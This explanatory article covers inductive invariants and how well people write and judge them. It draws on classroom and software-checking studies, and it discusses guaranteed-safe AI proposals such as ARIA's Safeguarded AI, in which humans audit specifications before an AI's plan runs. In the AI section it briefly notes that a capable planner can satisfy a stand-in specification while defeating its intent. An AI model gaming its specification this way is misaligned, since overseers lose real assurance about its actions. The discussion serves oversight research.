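# How well people understand, write and check invariants

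## What an invariant is and what a reviewer must judge

An invariant is a statement about a system that is true in every state the system can reach. Engineers use invariants to show that something bad never happens, such as two trains being on the same stretch of track at the same time. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare made invariants part of programming theory in the late 1960s, as a way to prove that a program does what its author wanted. People who design hardware, network protocols and control systems now use them too.

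Since about 2022, several AI safety researchers have proposed another use for invariants. Before a machine carries out a plan, a person would receive a precise statement of what the plan must and must not do, with a proof that the plan complies, and would use these to approve or reject it. Such proofs often depend on an invariant, so this process can protect people only if, among other things, reviewers can read an invariant and tell a good one from a bad one. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from outside AI, from programming courses, software projects and flawed published proofs.

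### States, steps and induction

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, and a step is a single permitted change from one state to the next. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and a step is a legal move. One invariant of chess is that a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares for as long as it is on the board. We can be sure of this without replaying every possible game. A bishop moves along a diagonal, and all the squares of a diagonal have the same colour, so a bishop on a light square ends its move on a light square.

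A statement that works this way is an inductive invariant: it is true at the start, and every permitted step preserves it, from any state that satisfies it, reachable or not. To put this in symbols, write s for a state and s′ for the state one step later. Start(s) means that the system can begin in s, Step(s, s′) that a permitted step leads from s to s′, I(s) that the proposed invariant is true of s, and Good(s) that s has the property somebody actually wants. For all s and s′, three conditions must hold (the arrow is "if … then", and ∧ is "and"):

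- Initiation: Start(s) ⇒ I(s)
- Consecution: I(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′)
- Sufficiency: I(s) ⇒ Good(s)

The names initiation and consecution follow Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, a study of the invariants of 21 well-known algorithms. Bhatia, Padhi and colleagues (2019), in *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference*, call an invariant "sufficient" when it also guarantees the wanted property. As Furia and colleagues point out, the invariant, I, can equivalently be seen as a region in the space of all conceivable states. Initiation means that the starting states are inside the region, consecution that no step leads out of it, and sufficiency that it contains no bad state. The system may never visit most of the region, which causes a good deal of trouble, as a small example shows.

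### A depot, a store and 100 units

Suppose depot A starts with a = 100 units of a product, store B starts with b = 0, and t = 0 units are in transit. Only two kinds of step can change these numbers. Shipping q units, where 0 ≤ q ≤ a, lowers a by q and raises t by q. Delivering q units, where 0 ≤ q ≤ t, lowers t by q and raises b by q. The owner wants to be sure that the depot and store together never hold more than 100 units, so the claim is a + b ≤ 100.

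Most people can see that the claim is true, because there were 100 units at the start and lorries only move them. The claim is therefore an invariant, but it is not inductive. In the state a = 60, b = 40, t = 10, the claim holds because a + b is exactly 100. Delivering the 10 units is a permitted step, but it raises b to 50 and a + b to 110, so the claim no longer holds and consecution fails. The state before the delivery is called a counterexample to induction, and some verification tools show such states to their users.

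The depot could never be in that state, because the state contains 110 units. But the claim a + b ≤ 100 does not mention t, so it does not rule out ten extra units in transit, and a person or machine checking one step at a time can rely only on the claim.

This makes a counterexample to induction ambiguous. Compare the claim b ≤ 50. The state a = 0, b = 50, t = 50 satisfies it, and delivering 10 more units breaks it. The depot can reach this state, unlike the earlier one, by shipping everything and delivering half, so b ≤ 50 is false. The two counterexamples look alike on paper. Telling them apart takes an argument about which states the system can reach, and induction was attractive because it avoids such arguments.

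A claim that is true but not inductive can be strengthened, which means adding conditions until it becomes inductive. For the depot, the strengthened claim is a + b + t = 100 and t ≥ 0. Initiation holds because at the start 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 and t = 0. Consecution holds because shipping and delivering both preserve the claim. Shipping q units makes the total (a − q) + b + (t + q), which is still 100, and t + q ≥ 0 because neither t nor q is negative. Delivering q units makes the total a + (b + q) + (t − q), which is also 100, and t − q ≥ 0 because nobody can deliver more than is in transit. The claim is sufficient because a + b = 100 − t and t ≥ 0, so a + b is at most 100.

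Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold:

| Claim | True at the start | Every step preserves it | Implies a + b ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≤ 100 | yes | no | yes |
| a + b + t = 90 and t ≥ 0 | no | yes | yes |
| a + b + t = 100 | yes | yes | no |
| a + b + t = 100 and t ≥ 0 | yes | yes | yes |

A tired reader might not notice that the claim a + b + t = 100 is too weak on its own. Without the clause t ≥ 0, it allows a + b = 105 and t = −5, and the owner's property no longer follows. Furia and colleagues call a clause that keeps some quantity at its original value a conservation invariant, and one that keeps the state within general limits a bounding invariant. Their invariant for Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, combines the two kinds, as the depot's does. One clause fixes the greatest common divisor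 of the two running values, and two more keep those values positive.

### Loops, classes, contracts and assertions

Most of what researchers know about people and invariants concerns programs, where the idea goes by several names. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a program loop starts and after each pass through it. Furia and colleagues and other writers on verification usually reserve the term for the inductive kind. *The nature of loops in programming* (Meyer, 2025) illustrates loop invariants with binary search, which looks for a number x in a sorted list by comparing x with the middle entry and discarding the half where x cannot be. The invariant is that x is in the list if and only if it is in the part still being searched. If that part becomes empty, x is not in the list.

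A loop invariant does not by itself prove that the loop stops. To prove that, programmers supply a separate quantity, the loop variant, which must shrink with every pass and cannot shrink forever. In binary search, the variant is the length of the part still to be searched. The invariant often helps by guaranteeing that the variant cannot fall below some limit. Meyer suspects that the need for two separate arguments is part of what makes the subject hard to teach.

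A class invariant is a statement that every object of a class (a type of data bundled with its operations) satisfies whenever outside code can use the object. The same induction applies, since creating an object must establish the statement and every public operation must preserve it. For example, an account object might have the class invariant that its balance equals the sum of its recorded transactions. A contract is the set of preconditions (what must be true before the code runs), postconditions (what the code then guarantees) and class invariants attached to a piece of code. An assertion is a condition in a program that the computer checks when execution reaches it, typically halting with an error if the condition is false. An assertion that never fails in a thousand test runs may still be false in some state that no test reached.

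In real programs, the connection between invariant and goal is often harder to see than in the depot example. Bhatia and colleagues describe a small, contrived program. It starts with i = j = 0 and with k and n not negative. While i ≤ n, it adds 1 to both i and j and stores a product in another variable, y. The goal is that afterwards either i + j + k ≥ 2n or y ≥ n². Their software found the invariant i ≥ 0, i ≤ j, k ≥ 0, which contains neither n nor y but is still enough to prove the goal. When the loop stops, i is greater than n. Since j is at least as large as i and k is not negative, i + j + k must be more than 2n. A reader who expected a good invariant to look like the goal would have wrongly rejected this one.

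### The reviewer's two judgements

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the depot's claim must judge whether it is inductive, which is a matter of logic. The reviewer must also judge whether it is the right property to check, which is not a matter of logic and calls for a different ability.

The claim and the list of permitted steps determine whether the claim is inductive. If both are written in a formal language, a verifier (a program that tries to prove that code or a model meets its specification) can often decide this without human help. The depot example is a few lines of linear arithmetic, which a verifier could check in a fraction of a second. Bhatia and colleagues distinguish checking a supplied invariant, which theorem provers now do automatically for many programs, from finding one, which no algorithm can do for every loop. People still have to judge inductiveness themselves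 when the invariant is in prose, when nobody has written the steps down formally, or when the prover fails to find a proof and returns a counterexample that they must interpret.

Proving that a property holds does not show that it is the right property. Suppose thieves take 30 units from the store. Then a + b falls, and a + b ≤ 100 remains true. That property is right for an owner worried about the insurance limit, but not for one worried about losing stock. Theft would break the strengthened claim, a + b + t = 100, but the verifier will reveal this only if the model includes theft as a permitted step. If the model includes only shipping and delivering, the verifier will certify the claim, and thieves can still empty the real store. Both claims also hold if all 100 units sit on lorries forever, so neither guarantees delivery. Judging whether a specification (a precise statement of what a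 system must and must not do) expresses what people actually want is called validation, and it requires knowledge of depots, thieves and insurers that is not in the formulas.

The two judgements can interfere with each other. A clean report from the verifier helps a reviewer judge whether an invariant is inductive, but not whether it rules out theft, and a reviewer in a hurry may assume it covers both.

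### Where the plan reviewer comes in

The proposal to put people in this position grew out of a disagreement about what advanced AI should look like. Much early writing on AI risk assumed a single powerful agent that forms plans internally and acts on them. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argued for dividing the work among AI systems. Some generate many candidate plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small, bounded tasks, with people guiding the selection. Drexler's examples include building a factory and developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning from execution and auditing. Because one system must hand its plan to another, the plan has to exist outside any single system, in a form that other systems can interpret. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to interpret it too, and that a poorly explained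 plan is a good candidate for rejection. This is a sensible default for the reviewer, though a well-explained plan can still be bad.

In December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketched a much more mathematical version. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, wrote it and later ran a British government programme on the idea. AI systems would help people build a formal model of the relevant part of the world and express what they want in the language of that model. Other systems would search for a policy and prove bounds on its behaviour, and stakeholders would read reports and decide whether to deploy it. One of the plan's explicit hypotheses is that there is a set of safety features that people can understand and that would make catastrophe very unlikely if the policy satisfied them all.

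In the questions and answers beneath the draft, davidad acknowledged that people judge formal statements badly, even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He offered three reasons for hope, all of them arguments rather than measurements. The best formal descriptions may turn out to be surprisingly compact. Google's code base runs to billions of lines, and at least three people have reviewed every one of them. And AI assistants could help, as long as people don't mistake reading an assistant's summary for understanding the formal text. The Google comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can run code and see what goes wrong, and later changes repair many of the faults that reviewers missed. If a plan must work the first time, faults in its specification can't be found and fixed this way.

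*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach in general form. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; at the depot, this would be the rules for shipping and delivering. The safety specification defines the acceptable effects, which would be the condition a + b ≤ 100. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it does; at the depot, this would be the program that checks the induction.

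The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would give, and several levels involve human readers. On the third level for world models, human experts in the field audit the whole model, which machine learning may have helped to write. On the fifth level for specifications, AI assembles the specification from parts, and people audit every part. Proofs, by contrast, require very little of people. The top level has proofs short enough for a person to read and check, but the level below is good enough, according to a footnote, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof of any length, and people then need to understand only that code.

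That footnote deals with inductiveness fairly convincingly, but it has no counterpart for validation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write specifications without a substantial gap between what one specifies and what one intends. They also acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for something vague like "harm" may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable planner optimises the stand-in. In the depot example, a planner told only to keep a + b low can do so by leaving the stock on the lorries. Auditing each part of the specification doesn't remove the difficulty, since a + b + t = 100 and t ≥ 0 are both sensible clauses, and a planner can satisfy both without the deliveries ever arriving. The paper suggests that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and generate cases where two candidates give different results, so that people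 have something concrete to look at.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in a plan proved safe over n steps. A reviewer who approves the model is in effect vouching that its chance of error per step is no higher than ε. For a depot where something outside the model happens once in a thousand steps, the lower bound on confidence is about 61% over 500 steps.

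### The programme in 2026

The proposal soon received funding. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme was built around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed specifications. Teams of people would have to audit the mathematical models, because every later guarantee would rest on them. Users would review the proven guarantees alongside sample trajectories (examples of how events might unfold under the plan), and groups of stakeholders would make the final decision on whether to deploy.

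ARIA has since abandoned much of that design. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In an interview that month, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that many of the needed abilities would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now has £59m in funding and is directed by Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Eight new projects, with £22m between them, are testing whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Earlier projects on physical systems will continue until their scheduled end. One of them concerns pharmaceutical supply chains, a problem similar to the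 depot example but larger. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. So the committee that approves or vetoes an AI's plan for the power grid is further off than it was in 2024. Reading specifications has meanwhile become more important. Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and audit both. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is funding interfaces to help with this, meant to show readers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

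The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals. By 2025, off-the-shelf language models given a formal specification could write a program and prove it correct for 82% of the tasks on one benchmark in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A small checker can confirm such proofs regardless of how the model found them. But ARIA warns that the specification may be incomplete and that the model of the attacker may omit real routes of attack. The agency therefore plans to supplement readers' validation with adversarial testing. Each team will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent group will then spend a week trying to break it.

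## Students learning to write loop invariants

Teachers at Åbo Akademi in Finland, Clemson in the United States and Liège in Belgium have studied the loop invariants their students write and the mistakes in them. Those students wrote their own invariants, whereas a plan reviewer has to judge someone else's. The closest classroom evidence on judging comes from mathematics, where researchers asked trainee teachers and computing students whether finished proofs by induction were correct.

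### Writing the invariant before the code

In 2007 and 2008, Åbo Akademi taught a course in which students wrote a program's precondition, postcondition and loop invariants before its code. *Invariant Based Programming in Education* (Mannila, 2010) examined 129 programs by the 23 students who completed the course, half of whom were in their first or second year. Each student had two assignments early in the course, two towards the end and two in the exam, and the assignments got harder. One early program tested whether a number is odd using only addition, and students could build on a ready-made definition of "odd". Later they had to define their own terms and write quantified statements, such as a claim about every entry in a list. One exam program had a loop inside another.

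Mannila found nine types of error in the invariants and divided them into severe and less severe. An error was severe if the invariant left out something essential, claimed too much, described the wrong problem, or set the wrong bounds on a variable or quantifier. The less severe errors were mostly faulty notation. In the early assignments, 31% of the invariants had no errors, and this share rose only slightly by the exam. The share without severe errors rose from 45% in the early assignments to 53% in the later ones and 60% in the exam.

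These figures depend on how Mannila classified students' errors, and the classification is sometimes generous. Suppose a program scans a list and uses a variable, isSorted, to record whether the entries so far are in order. The invariant should be that isSorted is true exactly when those entries are in order. If a student writes only that the entries are in order, Mannila counts this as a less severe error. But on an unsorted list, that statement becomes false as soon as the loop passes an entry that is out of place.

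The teaching probably helped, since the share of sound invariants rose while the assignments got harder, but there was no comparison class. Twelve students made fewer invariant errors in the exam than at the start, seven made more, and four made the same number. Students in their third year or later did no better in the exam than the novices. Mannila concludes that students had more trouble writing an invariant in logical notation than finding it. That is encouraging for reviewers, who can leave notation to a machine, but two in five exam invariants still had a severe error.

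In the later assignments, 22% of the invariants were incomplete. The figure would have been 9% without one assignment, in which the invariant had to say that something stays unchanged. Omitting such a clause is particularly relevant to reviewers because the omission is so hard to see. Another exercise from the course illustrates why the clause matters. A program goes through a list and replaces every odd number with 1. An obvious invariant is that every entry before position k is correct, meaning that it is 1 if the original was odd and the original number otherwise. This is true on every pass, but it is not inductive. Suppose the original list was just 3, the program has not processed any entries yet, and the list now contains 4. The invariant holds because there are no entries before position k. The program then leaves the 4 alone because it is even, and the invariant becomes false because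 the entry should be 1. The program can never get into this state, but the invariant only rules it out with a further clause saying that the entries from position k onwards are still the originals. This clause does the same job as t, the units in transit, in the depot example.

In some of the programs, the invariant was wrong because the student had solved a different problem from the one set. Such an invariant might still be inductive, so this is a failure of validation. Ambiguous problem statements can lead students to make this mistake. One exam question asked for the sum of "every m-th integer between 0 and n" and gave the answer for m = 3 and n = 10 as 15. That is 2 + 5 + 8, but a student who added up the multiples of 3 would get 18. A student could prove a program correct under either reading.

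### Trying again with a verifier

*Tool-Aided Loop Invariant Development* (Fowler, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) reports on loop invariants written by 272 third-year software engineering students at Clemson, who worked in 105 groups of two or three over three terms. Students received a short program and a formal specification, with only the loop invariant missing. The program moves items one at a time from the front of a queue Q to the back of a queue P until Q is empty. Students could test their invariants on an online verifier and try again.

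P₀ and Q₀ are the queues at the start, P and Q are the queues now, and P ∘ Q is the items of P followed by the items of Q. The precondition is that the two queues together hold at most three items, which is P's capacity. The postcondition is P = P₀ ∘ Q₀.

In seventeen recorded attempts, the proposed invariant was that the total number of items never changes (len(P) + len(Q) = len(P₀) + len(Q₀)). This is true at the start, and every pass preserves it by moving one item from Q to P, but it is too weak to prove that the loop meets its specification. Suppose P starts as ⟨1⟩ and Q as ⟨2, 3⟩. When Q is empty, the invariant guarantees only that P has three items. They could be ⟨3, 1, 2⟩, but the specification requires ⟨1, 2, 3⟩.

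Students who submitted this invariant were likely to find a sufficient one on their next attempt. The intended answer is P ∘ Q = P₀ ∘ Q₀, which fixes the order of the items as well as their number. In the example, the queues go from ⟨1⟩ and ⟨2, 3⟩ to ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨3⟩, and then to ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ and an empty queue. Joined together, they are ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ every time. In general, moving the front item of Q to the back of P does not change the joined list, so every pass preserves the invariant. When Q is empty, the joined list is P, and the postcondition follows.

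Fowler and colleagues think the verifier's feedback may explain the quick repair. Students began with the placeholder invariant "true", which gives the verifier no information. With this, the verifier could not prove that P always has room for another item, or that P ends up with the right contents. Adding the claim about the total number of items let it prove that P has room. The only remaining error was about P's contents, which is what the invariant still had to describe.

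The groups recorded 256 attempts at this task, of which 96 were correct. Seven kinds of error accounted for 102 of the other 160:

| Attempted invariant | Attempts | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| len(P) + len(Q) ≤ 3 (the precondition again) | 21 | Inductive, but too weak to prove the result |
| P has grown, e.g. len(P) = len(P₀) + 1 | 19 | False at the start, true only after one pass |
| len(P) + len(Q) = len(P₀) + len(Q₀) | 17 | Inductive, but too weak to prove the result |
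| Q₀ = P ∘ Q | 14 | False at the start unless P begins empty |
| Q is not empty (the loop condition again) | 13 | False when the loop stops |
| P = P₀ ∘ Q₀ (the postcondition again) | 11 | False at the start unless Q begins empty |
| len(P) ≤ 3 | 7 | True, but not inductive, and too weak |

Most of the remaining 58 attempts used irrelevant operations, such as cutting out part of a queue (17) or reversing one (7), or fitted no category. Attempts that merely copied the precondition or postcondition were common, but Fowler (2020) found in *Learning Loop Invariants* that students can develop an adequate invariant by starting from these familiar statements.

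The attempt len(P) ≤ 3 is not inductive, for the same reason as a + b ≤ 100 in the depot example. P never holds more than three items, because there are only three in total, but the statement also allows a state with three items in P and one still in Q. Another pass from that state would overfill P. Of the 160 wrong attempts, 38 (almost a quarter) were inductive but did not prove the postcondition. A reviewer told only that they had passed the induction check would have no reason to reject them. The Clemson verifier rejected them because the teachers had given it the right postcondition.

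In the first term, almost every group had finished by its seventh attempt. No group worked without the verifier, and the groups recorded their own attempts, so this does not prove that feedback speeds up learning. Students who can keep trying may also finish by trial and error, without understanding the answer. The researchers picked out "guess" as one of the keywords in the students' explanations.

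In the last of the three terms, 43 groups typed explanations of their answers. The researchers judged that 11 of these showed a full understanding, 24 a partial one and 8 none, although the groups recorded 38 correct invariants that term. Some groups may have understood more than they wrote. Only four of the eight groups that showed no understanding completed the next, slightly harder exercise, compared with 30 of the other 35. Groups that showed a partial understanding did about as well as those that showed a full one.

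### Drawing the invariant

Logical notation caused much of the trouble at Åbo, and first-year students at the University of Liège learn a method that avoids it. They draw the invariant as a diagram and derive the code from the drawing. *Graphical Loop Invariant Based Programming* (Brieven, Liénardy and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with a program that multiplies the integers from a to b. Students draw a number line from a to b and cut it with a movable vertical line. The program has already multiplied the integers to the left of the cut into a variable p and has yet to multiply those to the right. The variable i labels the first integer to the right. In symbols, the invariant is a ≤ i ≤ b + 1 and p = a × (a + 1) × … × (i − 1).

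Students work out the rest of the program by moving the cut. When the cut is at the far left, the program has not multiplied anything yet, so i starts at a and p at 1. When it is at the far right, nothing is left to do, so the loop stops when i = b + 1. In between, each pass multiplies p by i, which makes the invariant false because p now includes an integer still to the right of the cut. Adding 1 to i makes the invariant true again before the next pass.

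Brieven and Donnet (2026), in *Assessing Graphical Loop Invariant Based Programming Performance in a CS1 Course*, tested whether the diagrams help students who had already learned the method. They ranked the students by their marks on an exam question about it and divided them into four groups of similar ability. One group got no diagram, one got a diagram with blanks to fill in, one had to draw its own, and one got a complete and correct diagram. Everyone had an hour to write a program on paper. In the first session, 49 students wrote a program to compress a list of zeros and ones, so that four ones in a row become "4 1". In the second, 38 of them wrote a program to print a monthly calendar, and the groups swapped roles.

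Students given a complete diagram made the fewest errors. Seven of their 23 programs were free of errors, the best result of any group, and none ran forever, whereas the group without diagrams produced at least one endless loop in each session. However, a correct diagram also provides much of the solution, since it shows which variables are needed and how they relate. The comparison can't separate that help from the benefit of having a drawing. Also, among students who finished the calendar program, those without a diagram did better than those given a complete one. Brieven and Donnet blame the calendar diagram, which used one variable for two purposes. Even the clearer differences are tentative, because each group had only 9 to 13 students and one teaching assistant marked nearly all the work.

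The diagrams that students drew themselves were mostly poor. Diagrams earned one point for each of five things: the objects, their bounds, the positions and zones, the expressions holding the current result, and a description of the work done so far. The median score was 2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for students who filled in blanks. In the compression task, seven of the 12 students who drew their own diagram left out the list that receives the compressed data. An invariant that omits this result can't be used to show that the program has compressed anything correctly. Seven of the 12 also divided the input into two zones, where the teachers' diagram had four.

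Another common mistake was to run the loop to the end of the list's storage space instead of stopping at the marker where the data ended. Many students had copied this from earlier examples that went through the whole list. Filling in blanks did not help much. In the compression task, about a third of the students who had to fill in blanks found the diagram confusing, and only half wrote enough code for the researchers to analyse.

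The students who received a complete diagram had the task closest to a plan reviewer's, because they had to understand an invariant somebody else had written. Six of them said they couldn't use the diagram effectively, and two of those six didn't understand the purpose of one variable in the calendar diagram. Every complete diagram was correct, so we don't know whether anybody would have noticed an incorrect one.

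Motivation was also an obstacle. When Brieven and colleagues asked 70 students what encouraged them to use the diagrams or discouraged them, 36% mentioned the difficulty of the method, and 30% thought it was useless because they could write the code directly.

### Judging a finished proof by induction

A proof by mathematical induction has the same structure as an argument from an inductive invariant. The base step, which shows that a statement is true for the first number, corresponds to initiation. The inductive step, which shows that if the statement is true for k, it is true for k + 1, corresponds to consecution. In *Preservice teachers' knowledge of proof by mathematical induction*, Stylianides, Stylianides and Philippou (2007) asked 95 final-year students at the University of Cyprus to judge two proofs by induction. Seventy were education students, most of them future primary school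 teachers, and 25 were mathematics students, most of them future secondary school teachers.

One proof was for the claim that 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) always equals n² + 3. The sum is n², so the claim is false for every n. The inductive step still works, because adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to k² + 3 gives (k + 1)² + 3. The proof contained this step but no base step, which would have failed because n = 1 gives 1 = 4. The claim a + b + t = 90 in the depot example had the same defect.

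The other proof was valid. It showed that for every n from 5 upwards, 1 × 2 × … × n is greater than 2ⁿ. The answers were as follows:

| Judgement | Education: no base step | Education: valid proof | Mathematics: no base step | Mathematics: valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is invalid | 24% | 13% | 88% | 8% |
| It shows that the statement is always true | 53% | 54% | 0% | 92% |
| It shows that the statement is true in some cases | 17% | 29% | 12% | 0% |
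| No opinion | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The education students were as likely to accept the proof of a false statement as the proof of a true one, so their approval was almost no evidence that a proof was valid. These students had taken university courses that covered induction, and admission to their department was highly competitive. The mathematics students did far better, so training, or whatever leads people to study mathematics, makes a large difference to how well people judge proofs. The valid proof was deliberately awkward because it didn't cover n = 4, where the inequality is also true. For this reason, some education students rejected the proof or said that it worked only in some cases.

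Both proofs had a correct inductive step, so the study tested whether people notice a missing base case. It did not test whether they would notice an inductive step that fails, which would be harder and is what a reviewer has to do when checking a claim such as a + b ≤ 100.

Interviews showed that some students had reached correct judgements through weak reasoning. One mathematics student rejected the faulty proof because it didn't check n = 1, but also insisted that the inductive step was false because the equation is false for n = 1. An education student who had noticed the missing base step thought the inductive step guaranteed that the equation held for some number. Neither understood that the inductive step is conditional and can be valid even if the statement is never true. Some students also seem to have judged the proofs by their form. Two education students who pointed out the missing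 base step had not tried n = 1 themselves. *Prospective Teachers' Understanding of Proof* (Stylianides, Stylianides and Philippou, 2005), an earlier paper on the valid proof, reports that the mathematics students who accepted it mostly said only that it followed the steps of the method correctly.

Even good students find it hard to treat "if the statement is true for k, it is true for k + 1" as a single claim. Arnold and Norton (2017), in *Mathematical Actions, Mathematical Objects, and Mathematical Induction*, interviewed Trevor, a student who had earned an A in a course on proofs. When they asked him to negate a statement of the form "P implies Q", he answered "P implies not Q". The correct negation is "P is true and Q is false". A counterexample to induction has this form, because the invariant is true in one state and false after a permitted step. A student who makes Trevor's mistake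 may not know what to look for when searching for a counterexample.

Students can also accept a correct proof without understanding it. In *Identifying and Sharpening Students' Conceptions of Induction in a Coursework Context* (2026), Khera, Chekuri and colleagues interviewed nine computing students at the University of Illinois, most of them on honours courses. All nine wrote an induction proof of a formula for a sum, with hints for finding the formula, but only five gave a standard explanation of why induction works. The researchers then showed them a proof that any number of juice packs from 8 upwards can be made up from boxes of 3 and 5. The proof had three base cases, 8, 9 and 10, because adding a box of 3 to each of these gives 11, 12 and 13, and so on. All nine correctly said that the proof was correct, but only five could explain the choices made in it. One thought there were three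 base cases because 8 packs need both sizes of box, 9 need only small boxes and 10 need only large ones.

Seven of the students then worked on the same problem with boxes of 4 and 5. All seven realised that they needed four base cases. But three claimed that the boxes can make every number from 9 upwards, although no combination makes 11.

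## Programmers writing checks for a missile-interceptor program

The Clemson students worked on a correct program that lacked only an invariant. A plan reviewer can't assume that the plan is correct, and needs statements that will be false if something is wrong with it. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, tested how well people write such statements. They asked 24 graduate students to add run-time checks to programs that contained faults. A run-time check is an assertion, sometimes with extra code to work out whether it holds. The researchers already had a list of faults in the programs, so they could count how many of them the checks missed, which is hard to do with field data on assertions.

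### Eight programs with known faults

The programs came from an earlier experiment on reliability. Some critical systems run several versions of a program side by side and act on the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, two or more will then fail together on only about three inputs in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports that students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same requirements document, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

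Each program reads a list of points from an imaginary radar track and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. To do this, it tests a series of geometric conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results.

For the study of checks, Leveson and colleagues used eight of these programs, which had 20 known faults in total, and assigned three students to each program. The students first wrote checks from the requirements alone, then received their program's code and added checks to it.

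The faults the students were looking for were hard to find, because the obvious mistakes were already gone. All 27 programs in the earlier experiment had given correct answers on more than 99% of inputs, and 23 of them on more than 99.9%. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 200 random tests have only an 18% chance of including a failure.

### What the students found

The students wrote 477 checks from the requirements alone, and added an average of 37 checks each to the programs. Only 34 checks, fewer than one in twenty, were effective, meaning that they detected an error caused by a fault. The other checks were not necessarily bad, because most of the code was correct and even a good check finds no errors in correct code.

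Only four of the 34 effective checks came from the requirements alone. The program's final results are yes-or-no answers, which are hard to check without working them out again. Someone who has read the code can also check the distances, angles and radii that the program calculates along the way. Practice may explain part of the difference, since everyone wrote the requirements-based checks first. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of judging a plan from its goals alone. In the depot example, the claim a + b ≤ 100 comes from the owner's goal, but the missing quantity t appears only in the description of how the depot works.

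The students detected 12 of the 20 known faults. They found six of these by reading the code rather than from a failed check. Having to write checks may have made them read more carefully, but the experiment can't show this because it had no group that only read the code.

Checks also exposed six previously unknown faults, bringing the number of detected faults to 18. Three students worked on each program, but 15 of these faults had only one finder. The other three had two or three finders each, so there were between 21 and 24 finds in total. With the eight known faults that everyone missed, there were 26 faults, and three students had a chance to find each one, making 78 opportunities. On average, a student therefore found a given fault less than a third of the time, while the combined checks of each program's three students found 18 of the 26 faults, or 69%. Both figures would be lower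 if the programs had further undiscovered faults.

This is an argument for having several reviewers work separately rather than trusting any one of them, especially as it was hard to predict who would do well. Some students wrote much better checks than others, but neither their experience, the time they spent, nor the number of checks they wrote predicted their success. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it doesn't support choosing reviewers by their years of experience or judging a review by its length.

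Methods can differ as much as people do in which faults they find. Timothy Shimeall's 1989 dissertation, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, compared five methods on another set of independently written programs: voting between versions, run-time checks, testing, code reading, and automated data-flow analysis. Most of the faults were each found by only one of the five methods.

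Many checks also signalled errors that did not exist, and some students introduced new faults while adding checks. A check is code, and its writer may have misunderstood the requirements. If a check raises a false alarm, the condition it tests does not always hold in a correct program, so that condition would have failed as an invariant too.

### Why checks missed faults

Some checks missed a fault because they tested the wrong variables, some because they were in the wrong place, and some because they reused the faulty code they were supposed to check. An invented fault in the circle condition can illustrate all three mistakes.

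Suppose a programmer decides whether three points fit inside a circle of radius r by calculating the circle that passes through all three and comparing its radius with r. This works for some triangles, but not for long, flat ones. The circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13, but a circle with its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5 also contains all three points. If r is 6, the points fit, but the program reports that they don't.

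A student could check this answer by calling the program's own radius function again. The function would return 13 again, the check would pass, and the student would be more confident in a wrong answer. To detect the fault, the check needs to compute the answer in a different way. For example, it could draw a circle with the triangle's longest side as its diameter and test whether the third point is inside. If it is, and half the side's length is no more than r, the program must report that the points fit.

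Even this check is useless in the wrong place. A student might put it in the branch that runs after the points have passed the test, but on the faulty input the program takes the other branch and never reaches the check. Checking the wrong variables has a similar effect. Some of the launch conditions concern points a fixed number of places apart in the list. A check on three neighbouring points may be correct about those points without testing the ones the condition uses.

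### Faults that voting missed

The six new faults are the best evidence in favour of checks. The earlier experiment had not revealed them, although it compared the students' 27 versions and a reference version on a million inputs. Leveson and colleagues attribute the difference to checks being able to examine a program's internal state, whereas voting compares only the final results.

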